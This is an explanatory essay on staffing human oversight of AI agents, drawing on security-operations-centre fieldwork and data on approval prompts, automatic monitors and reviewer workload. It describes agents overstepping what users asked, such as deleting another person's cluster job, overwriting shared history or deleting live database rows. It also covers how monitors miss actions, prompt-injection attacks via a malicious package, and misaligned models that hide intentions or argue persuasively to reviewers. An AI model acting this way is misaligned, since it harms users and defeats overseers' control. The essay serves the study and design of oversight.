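# Staffing the oversight of AI agents: lessons from fieldwork in security operations centres

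## Security operations centres, agent oversight and the fieldwork

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its front-line analysts spend their shifts examining alerts from monitoring software, nearly all of which turn out to need no action. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others pay an outside provider, which may watch many clients' networks at once. Vielberth, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Security Operations Center*, reviewed 158 academic papers and found no agreed definition of a SOC. Some researchers limit the term to network monitoring, while others use it for all of an organisation's security operations.

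Companies that run AI agents now need people for similar work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. It may delete files, send data to other machines or change a live database, and some of these actions need a reviewer, a person who approves them beforehand or checks them afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* argues that the infrastructure for monitoring agents is not yet mature enough for the number in use, although regulators and safety experts assume that it is.

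SOCs have been doing their own version of oversight for about twenty years. For more than ten of those years, researchers have interviewed analysts, visited them at work and in some cases taken jobs alongside them. Many of their findings concern staffing, such as how long a person can usefully look at alerts, what that person needs to know and whom they can ask. Only some of these findings should hold for people who oversee AI agents, and working out which ones requires a fairly exact picture of both jobs.

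### An alert's path through a SOC

*A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes how alerts moved through the SOC of a multinational company, called Corp-I in the paper. The SOC monitored around 350,000 devices day and night, with 20 analysts at the first level and two at the second. Analysts worked ten-hour shifts, four days a week, with at least two first-level analysts on each shift.

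An alert there began at a firewall, a web proxy or an intrusion prevention system, which inspects network traffic for signs of attack. These sensors sent their records to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which converted them to a common format and compared them with rules. The company's engineers wrote the rules, each of which described a pattern that might indicate a threat. When records matched a rule, an alert appeared in a queue called the Main Channel.

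A first-level, or Tier 1, analyst picked an alert from the queue and put their name on it so that nobody else would take it. They then had three minutes to mark it as a false positive (one that needs no action) and ask the engineers to improve the rule, or to respond in another way. They could silence further alerts from the same machine for a few hours, put a suspicious address on a watch list, or open a case. An alert that needed more than three minutes went to a second queue, where another Tier 1 analyst could investigate at length. The SOC called these two analysts the pilot and the co-pilot, and they swapped roles every two hours.

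If the co-pilot could not settle the matter, a Tier 2 analyst took over. Passing a case to someone with more skill, access or authority is called escalation. The next level above Tier 2 was a separate incident management team, which could, for instance, copy a suspect machine's memory and study the malware in it. Each case had a severity grade that determined how far it was escalated. Tier 1 analysts closed severity 4 cases themselves, severity 3 cases needed Tier 2, and severity 2 cases needed incident management. Severity 1 meant possible involvement of legal authorities or massive damage to the company's reputation.

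One of the paper's researchers worked at Corp-I as a Tier 1 analyst and recorded a case from start to finish. An intrusion prevention system reported that a machine had downloaded a file that exploited a weakness in Java. The analyst saw from the port number that the sender was a web server, opened the site in a browser and found an odd page with a single link, supposedly to a well-known terminal program. The analyst downloaded the file and submitted it to malware-scanning websites, most of which classed it as malicious. The operations manager then asked for a search of the logs for every machine in the same part of the network, because attackers had compromised whole groups of machines of that type before. The search found a few others that were also exchanging suspicious traffic. The SOC opened a severity 2 case, and incident management began to look for the root cause.

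Only the first fact in this chain came from the alert. The rest depended on an analyst who was free to visit a suspect site and download a file, and on a manager who remembered the history of that part of the network.

Corp-I's arrangement is close to the standard one that Vielberth and colleagues draw from the literature. In their version, Tier 1 sorts alerts, decides which are justified and ranks them by urgency. Tier 2 works out the scope of an attack and plans how to contain it and recover. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for threats that no alert has revealed. A SOC manager hires, trains and evaluates the staff and reports to senior executives. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) adds that managers expect lower tiers to finish faster, because the harder incidents move up to higher tiers.

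Many SOCs work differently, however. Corp-II, the second company in the 2014 paper, had no tiers among its own analysts. They all held the same job, with the more experienced people taking the more severe incidents, and an outside provider handled the first-tier tickets. Software automatically closed low-severity tickets it had created if they were more than seven days old and no analyst had picked them up, so some tickets were closed without anyone having looked at them. At the third site, a public university, four analysts covered a campus with about 50,000 devices online, and they also managed firewalls and checked compliance with payment-card rules. Findings from a Corp-I shift, where people do nothing but examine alerts for ten hours, may not apply to those four analysts.

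### An agent action's path to a person

A human can review an AI agent's actions before or after they run. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Each such request, covering a single action, is called an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers faced dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and users approved 97% of the prompts. In August 2026 the company made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

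Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an agent's actions are now handled. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once, and so do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Edits to files inside the project also run, because they can be reviewed later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project, goes to a monitor (an AI model or other automatic check that reads agents' actions and flags suspicious ones).

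The monitor first gives only a yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. It examines the action again only if that first answer is to block, and this second time it reasons in writing before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned.

When the monitor blocks an action, the refusal normally goes back to the agent with a reason, rather than to a person. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the monitor refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops and hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried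 to delete it. The monitor is meant to block this, since the job might have belonged to somebody else.

The monitor's first stage plays roughly the same role as the SIEM's rules at Corp-I, and its second stage does what a Tier 1 analyst there did in three minutes. Software now does the first sorting, and people see mostly what it could not resolve. Corp-I's founders had deliberately rejected this arrangement. Sundaramurthy and colleagues report that the founders had earlier used a product that ranked alerts and showed only those above a threshold, and had dropped it because it left analysts too little say. They believed that a human should decide on every alert the rules produced. Anthropic's opposite choice is understandable, given that 97% of prompts were approved, but it means that nobody looks at the dangerous actions the monitor lets through, at least when they happen.

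The second arrangement catches some of these later, by reviewing what agents have already done. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies watch the agents they use for their own research and engineering. The companies worry that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could exploit its access, for example to sabotage research on the risks of AI. A monitor therefore reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags the suspicious ones. Further filters may discard some of the flags. Human reviewers examine the rest, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

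There are two kinds of reviewer: members of a dedicated team, who read records of tasks that other people set, and workers who supervise their own agents while trying to get something else done. Their working conditions differ in almost every respect that matters for staffing.

The worker has the advantage of knowing what they asked for, and can refuse an action before any harm occurs. But review interrupts their work, and does so increasingly often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions an engineer who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, some of them unattended jobs that compile his daily notes. At Corp-I, an analyst who was unsure passed the alert up to Tier 2, whereas Claude Code passes the problem to the user, who has no one above them to pass it to unless the employer has set up a further escalation step.

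A member of a dedicated team is in a position much more like an analyst's, because their job is to judge flags that a machine raises about strangers' work. This comparison is based on the task, not on observations of such a team at work. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring.

### How researchers studied SOCs

It is hard for outsiders to learn how SOCs work because analysts have little time and handle information that could help an attacker. The 2014 paper describes a close community of professionals who mostly pass on operational knowledge in person, without writing it down. Even a willing analyst may be unable to explain a judgement, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot easily put into words. If an interviewer asks how the analyst knew to distrust the page with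 the single link, the answer may be honest but omit most of how the analyst reached that judgement.

For these reasons, a group initially based at Kansas State University turned to participant observation, the main method of anthropological fieldwork. The researcher joins a community, does the same work as its members, keeps detailed notes and learns to see the job as they see it. In *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) say they adopted this method after years of interviews and short visits. The anthropologist Michael Wesch trained computer science students, who then took jobs as analysts. The students kept journals of every incident and communication, with instructions to record facts, not opinions, and met weekly with the research team to discuss what they had seen.

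An early report on the project at ACSAC, a computer security conference, described three students who answered incident tickets and managed firewalls in a university's IT security office. Schneier (2014), in *Studying Network Incident Response Teams Using Anthropological Methods*, noted that one researcher had spent 15 months in a university SOC by July 2014, and that the work so far concerned method more than results. The research grant ran from September 2013 to August 2017, according to CPS-VO's *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*.

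The method surprised the researchers, which is the clearest sign that it was worth the effort. After years of interviews and visits, they still expected urgent investigations, quick teamwork and many advanced tools. Within a few weeks they found boredom instead, and their first fieldworker was burned out.

Two interview studies add the breadth that fieldwork lacks. Kokulu and colleagues published the first in 2019. The second, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), examined how analysts decide whether an alert is real. Only the student project is ethnography in the strict sense, where the researcher spends a long time living among the people studied.

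| Study | Method | People | SOCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundaramurthy and colleagues | Work as analysts, with field notes, for about four and a half years | Five students in the 2017 article, seven by the project's end | Two academic, three corporate |
| Kokulu and colleagues | Interviews of 45 minutes | Eight analysts, ten managers | Six industry sectors; 13 people in internal SOCs, five in outsourced ones |
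| Alahmadi and colleagues | Online survey, then interviews of about an hour | 20 in the survey, 21 in the interviews | Seven in the interviews: five outside providers, two internal |

Researchers in both interview studies struggled to find people willing to talk, and how they recruited participants affects what each study can show. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people at 46 companies, but in the first round only people they already knew replied. They found six more participants by asking managers and analysts to refer each other, which let them compare the two sides of the same organisation. That comparison is the study's particular strength, but they acknowledge that a manager who picks the analyst for an interview may not pick a typical one. They also warn that some participants may have answered untruthfully because the subject was sensitive. Two people coded the transcripts independently,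 and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is usually regarded as substantial.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior staff, who forwarded the survey and arranged the interviews. Some organisations asked to read the survey questions first. One had several employees interviewed together, a setting in which people are unlikely to complain about a colleague. Another interview ran long because the analyst repeatedly stopped to deal with a live incident. The researchers argue that they needed management's backing more than a random sample, since analysts whose employers count their closed tickets are worse off if they give up an hour. They stopped recruiting when interviews no longer raised new themes. Very few appeared after the thirteenth interview and none after the nineteenth, which suggests they had heard most of what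 this group had to say. A different group might have raised other themes, and five of the seven SOCs were in the United Kingdom and most were in the security business. The researchers used the survey to choose interview questions and, with 20 respondents, claim no statistical significance for it.

The fieldwork has weaknesses of another kind. It covered only five SOCs, and the observers were students in junior posts, who saw managers' work mostly as subordinates. They also changed what they were observing. At one site they built a tool that sped up the handling of malware alerts, and the SOC manager then gave that work to a compliance analyst who was not comfortable with it. The project's best-known theory, which traces burnout to the way SOCs manage their people, appears in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*. Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues developed it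 from six months of observation at a single corporate SOC, then checked it against field notes from one university. The frustrated analyst called Adam, whose day opens the 2017 article, is a composite of several accounts, which makes him a fair illustration of what the fieldworkers saw but not evidence of how common it was.

A further problem is that all three studies collected their data before companies used AI agents widely, and their participants assumed a division of labour between people and software that has since shifted. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of the 20 respondents agreed that automated systems alone could not carry out the detection and preliminary analysis of security events. Many companies now leave the first sorting of agents' actions to software, and AI is changing SOC work itself. Research has not caught up with these changes. *Before the Vicious Cycle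 Starts* (Thimmaraju, 2026) studies the roles in a SOC and how to design them to prevent burnout, but leaves how AI alters what those roles require to later work.

### When a finding carries over

It is safer to apply a SOC finding to agent oversight because its cause is also present there than because the two jobs are similar. Sundaramurthy and colleagues saw phishing attackers change their techniques almost every week, and they argue that analysts need permission to depart from the playbook, the written procedure for handling one kind of alert. Playbooks become outdated because attackers react to the defence. A reviewer whose flags come mainly from agents that misread instructions has no such opponent, so a fixed playbook may remain useful for much longer.

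Six causes explain much of what the SOC studies report: the volume of alerts, the rarity of true cases, missing context, pressure from metrics, lack of authority, and an adversary who adapts. Not all of them occur in agent oversight, and some affect one kind of reviewer but hardly affect the other.

People who answer approval prompts by hand face a high volume of them. For a dedicated team, the volume depends on how much the monitor and filters let through, which the company partly controls. True cases seem to be rare for everyone. Anthropic wanted to test its monitor on real instances of overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes beyond what its user would approve. It could assemble only 52, alongside 10,000 ordinary actions. The company says it found so few because an agent first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then somebody has to notice. Both figures are test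 set sizes, so they don't show how often overeager behaviour occurs.

The two kinds of reviewer differ most in how much context they have. In interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, the most common complaint was missing information about devices and networks, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers. One manager had no full inventory of the equipment his SOC was supposed to defend. Someone on a dedicated team who reads the record of a stranger's task is in much the same position. The worker who set the task knows what they meant by it, but may still not know what an action will affect. Anthropic's list of honest mistakes includes an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, and its user could easily make the same error.

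Metrics put different kinds of pressure on dedicated review teams and on workers who approve an agent's actions. One SOC in the 2014 paper counted and timed the tickets that each analyst processed in a day. A company could easily do the same to a dedicated review team, and would then have reason to expect the consequences that SOCs have seen. Employers are less likely to count a worker's approvals, but they do count finished work. Anthropic recommends its automatic check partly because business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). A worker under pressure to produce has a motive to approve quickly, even if nobody measures the reviewing.

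The composite analyst Adam hears "no access" whenever he tries to check something, and learns to escalate anything that would need real investigation. A worker overseeing their own agent can refuse any action it asks permission for, so findings that stem from analysts' lack of authority should mostly not apply to them. A dedicated reviewer cannot refuse actions because they review them afterwards. Their authority depends on whether they can then stop the agent or withdraw its passwords, or can only write a report for somebody who can.

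Whether there is an adversary depends on why the agent went wrong. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, a prompt injection and a misaligned model. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page or file to hijack the agent, and these attackers adapt to defences just as phishers do. A misaligned model might adapt too. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such models in practice at the time, and it tuned its monitor to overeagerness and honest mistakes. According to GovAI, after-the-fact monitoring inside AI companies exists largely because of concern about misaligned models. A dedicated team may therefore have to prepare for an opponent that it seldom or never meets, while most of its flags have more ordinary causes.

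The rule has two weak points. First, it assumes the researchers' explanations are correct. Where an explanation rests on one or two SOCs, finding the same cause in a new setting is a reason to look for the same problem, but does not prove that it will appear. Second, the rule does not cover conditions that SOCs never had. An agent can argue persuasively for what it is about to do, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved the step earlier. Anthropic hides the agent's own text from its monitor for this reason, but a person who reads the full transcript also reads those arguments. Firewall alerts contain no such arguments, so the SOC studies offer no evidence on how well reviewers resist them.

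## Deciding which agent actions a person reviews

SOC analysts nearly always review past events, because a sensor has to record an event before it can raise an alert. Companies that run agents have more choice, since their software can hold an action until somebody reviews it. They can ask a person to approve every action, or only the agent's plan and the few irreversible steps. They can also let the agent work and have reviewers examine flagged cases afterwards, or leave the decisions to a monitor and call a person only when the agent gets stuck. The choice largely determines how many decisions people face and what they know when they make them.

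### What each arrangement asks of the reviewer

Having a person approve every action seems the most careful arrangement, but it also demands the most from that person. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended effects, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

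Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one, but the reviewer has to understand the task well enough to notice what the plan leaves out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin, for example, stops for its user to approve a plan and stops again when it has a pull request ready.

Plan approval is limited because the agent may not follow the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers put much of their effort into drafting plans with the agent and checking its finished work, and they rarely watched it run. Several judged the finished work against the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human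 Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar limit when 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

A company can also require approval for irreversible actions, which seem to be few. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they make up 0.8% of agents' actions, and gives emailing a customer as an example. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made that estimate from almost a million actions, with little information about the systems that customers had built around them. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, because deleting a file may be trivial in a scratch folder but disastrous on a shared drive.

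After-the-fact review is the closest of these arrangements to SOC work. The reviewer has the whole record and isn't holding anyone up, but any harm has already occurred. The reviewer must also work out what evidence would reveal a fault, which is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked agents' work by running tests and inspecting outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an improved view of the agent's record helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

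When a monitor decides whether to approve an agent's actions, the agent rarely interrupts people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example from use inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. A second agent reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven, and after four of the refusals the first agent found a safer way to continue. The user had to deal with the remaining three, whereas manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions. But the software could not settle those three cases, and they reach someone who may have stopped following the session hours ago.

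### Anthropic's comparison of people and a monitor

Anthropic made the monitor-led arrangement, which it calls auto mode, its default partly because of an experiment it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

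Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding the testers' refusals to the monitor's would have stopped only six more, leaving 110 that got past both. Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

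Anthropic's usage data suggests that real users behave in much the same way. Its best-known figure, that users approve 97% of prompts, is weak evidence, because approving nearly every command is correct if nearly every command is safe. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". An employer whose policy requires a person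 to approve every action should check its employees' settings files before relying on that policy.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with sessions in auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had all been flagged by its safety system, and came from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

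The exact figures are doubtful because the testers had no stake in the code and did not know the systems it would affect. A developer who sees a command aimed at their own database will probably look harder. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the monitor's rate. The decline over a session is less certain than the gap between the testers and the monitor. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to plant the command, and testers who clicked quickly may simply have got through more prompts.

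The flagged sessions involved real projects, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand. Users who follow that advice use manual approval for their most dangerous work, which would raise that mode's share of serious harm even if they reviewed carefully. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

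Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it designed the monitor, commissioned the test of it and profits when agents run for longer. It reports that, for customers who use auto mode, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, especially those about prompt injection. He readily accepted, though, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, and the experiment supports that point. It does not show how well people would judge a few carefully chosen prompts presented with the relevant facts.

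### Why people miss the dangerous command

Attention fades over a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people follow a pointer as it stepped around a blank dial for two hours and report the few times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. This finding is as relevant to SOCs as to agent oversight, since an analyst at Corp-I, the corporate SOC described earlier, sorted the main queue for two hours before swapping roles. The decline among Anthropic's testers looks similar, but habit probably contributed too, because the testers had to respond to every prompt while Mackworth's observers mostly sat and watched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without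 scrutiny, as a core weakness of such prompts.

Rarity also makes people miss targets. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails to deal with in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. As an automatic filter removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a prevalence paradox.

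Approval prompts appear to be at the difficult end of that range. In OpenAI's example, a user who handled every approval by hand would have faced 720 prompts, and the reviewing agent refused seven of them, about 1%.

A monitor can make the problem worse, depending on what it removes. An email filter removes attacks, so attacks become rarer among the emails a person sees. A monitor that allows routine commands and passes on the doubtful ones removes harmless cases, so a larger share of what the person sees should be refused. This is a good reason to put the monitor in front of the reviewer, but people who review only what the monitor has already allowed should not be expected to catch much.

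However, increasing the share of queued actions that should be stopped only helps up to a point. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model handled eight safe actions and left the other ten to the participants. This group stopped slightly fewer of the overreaching actions, 53.9%, even though they made up seven of the ten it reviewed.

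Participants may have approved overreaching actions partly because they did not mind them. Of those who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would call harmful. About a third of that group allowed something more serious, the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The comparison with this group is weaker because Yan placed some later recruits in it without random assignment. Still, all three groups show that a person may approve an overreaching action even when a monitor consults them at exactly the right moment.

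An approval prompt may lack information the reviewer needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so even an attentive reviewer has no reason to refuse unless they know what the file contains.

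To test whether more information improves decisions, Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests to approve or refuse, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the command reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. Presenting the same facts as a statement of the action's consequence reduced it to 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the consequence statement. People also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests when they had more to read. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it suggests that a worthwhile decision takes about twice as long as one based on a short description, which is more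 time than people will spend hundreds of times a day.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Timing and language help to explain the difference. A plan arrives while the user is still thinking about the task and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to achieve, whereas a shell command arrives in the middle of something else and may require expertise to decode. Users who read plans also regularly find something to change, even if only an approach they dislike, which gives them a reason to read the next one. Many of the rejections probably came from users who wanted a different design, so the 39% does not measure how often users would notice a dangerous step in an otherwise sensible plan.

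### What the monitor misses

Anthropic's monitor also makes mistakes, and the 89% figure may overstate its performance because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In March 2026 Anthropic published a harder test, based on the 52 real cases of overeager behaviour mentioned earlier. The monitor's quick first stage missed 6.6% of them and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to avoid about 800 wrong blocks per 10,000 ordinary actions.

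17% of 52 cases is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The monitor identifies this as destructive but treats the instruction as permission, so it does not refer the question to the user, who could have settled it in seconds.

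Later tests gave better results, though they measured other things. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence for the monitor, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The injection test did not reassure Willison. He described a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack.

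OpenAI's reviewing agent refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent does not check actions.

### Which decisions deserve a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its own testers missed more than 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if reviewers work under better conditions than the testers did, with few requests, enough information about the consequences and some responsibility for the system. A company that mixes its riskiest commands in with hundreds of routine ones follows the advice without creating those conditions.

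A person's prior approval is therefore most important for actions where a mistake would be permanent or would affect other people, especially if it is unclear whether the user asked for the action. Examples include overwriting shared history, deleting data from a live database and sending confidential files outside the company. Software should request approval for these even when an earlier instruction seems to cover them, because Anthropic's monitor most often makes mistakes when judging whether the user consented. The request should state what will change and for whom. If irreversible actions really are below 1% of the total, a worker supervising one agent can consider each of them properly, but a team covering thousands of agents must first calculate how many it would have to review.

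Someone should also approve the plan for a long task, preferably the person who set the task, because they can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has built hours of work on it. Approving the plan should not count as approving every step that follows, though Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest that developers readily treat it that way.

People can review most other actions afterwards, provided that somebody can still undo them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of division, with logging and later checks for low-risk steps and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving an email as a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. This is often the easiest improvement to make, and it means that a person no longer has to judge those actions in advance, under time pressure. Willison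 goes further and prefers to run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm, which leaves fewer dangerous actions for anyone to judge.

Routine shell commands do not need human review, and asking a person to approve them uses up attention that other decisions need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that beyond a certain point, sending that person more cases can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. On present evidence, a monitor is the better choice for routine commands, and it is increasingly the default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of 12 November. An employer who wants a person to approve particular actions now has to arrange it.

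People still need a way to step in when the agent hasn't asked them to. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving steps to watching the work, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The interruptions are only partly reassuring, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and few of the reasons Anthropic lists have much to do with danger.

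A dedicated team cannot easily take over these decisions from the worker, because many approvals depend on what the user meant by an instruction such as "clean up the PR", which the team does not know. Its members are better suited to reviewing actions afterwards, when they have time to read the whole record and can ask the user before reaching a judgement. If a company wants them to approve actions in advance, it should limit the requests to cases where the rule does not depend on the user's wishes, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company.

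## Working out how many reviewers are needed

The size of a dedicated review team depends mostly on how often its monitor flags harmless actions. Dangerous actions are so rare that they add almost nothing to the workload, but reviewers have to examine all the other flags to find them. An employer can estimate the workload before hiring anyone if it knows how many actions the monitor checks, how often it flags harmless ones and how long a reviewer spends on each flag.

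### From flags to headcount

The calculation starts with the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous. Call this p. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that the monitor misses, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flags that are true = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The part before the division sign is the dangerous actions that the monitor flags. The part in square brackets is everything it flags, dangerous or harmless.

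Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week, and ten of those are dangerous. Its monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the same rates as Anthropic's two-stage check in the March test. Each week the monitor flags about eight of the ten dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged action in 480 is dangerous.

If a flag takes ten minutes to review, the team needs about 670 hours of reviewing a week. The time per flag depends heavily on the reviewers' tools. A full-time employee might average 25 hours of reviewing a week after leave, training, meetings and breaks, so the company would need about 27 reviewers.

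The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the filter's error rates. With the error rates of Anthropic's quick first stage alone (8.5% false flags and 6.6% misses), the same company would get 85,000 flags a week and need about 570 reviewers. The 540 extra reviewers would find, on average, one more dangerous action a week.

| Assumptions | Flags a week | True flags | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
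| Starting case | 4,000 | 8 | 27 |
| First stage of the filter only | 85,000 | 9 | 570 |
| 100 dangerous actions a week, not ten | 4,100 | 83 | 27 |
| Three minutes per flag, not ten | 4,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Ten times as many actions of every kind | 40,000 | 83 | 267 |
| Monitor checks a random quarter of actions | 1,000 | 2 | 7 |

Even if dangerous actions became ten times as common, the number of reviewers needed would stay the same, because harmless flags fill the reviewers' time. Those flags will keep arriving, so a manager can't safely shrink the team just because it has found nothing for months. If agent use grows, the number of reviewers needed grows in direct proportion unless the filter also improves.

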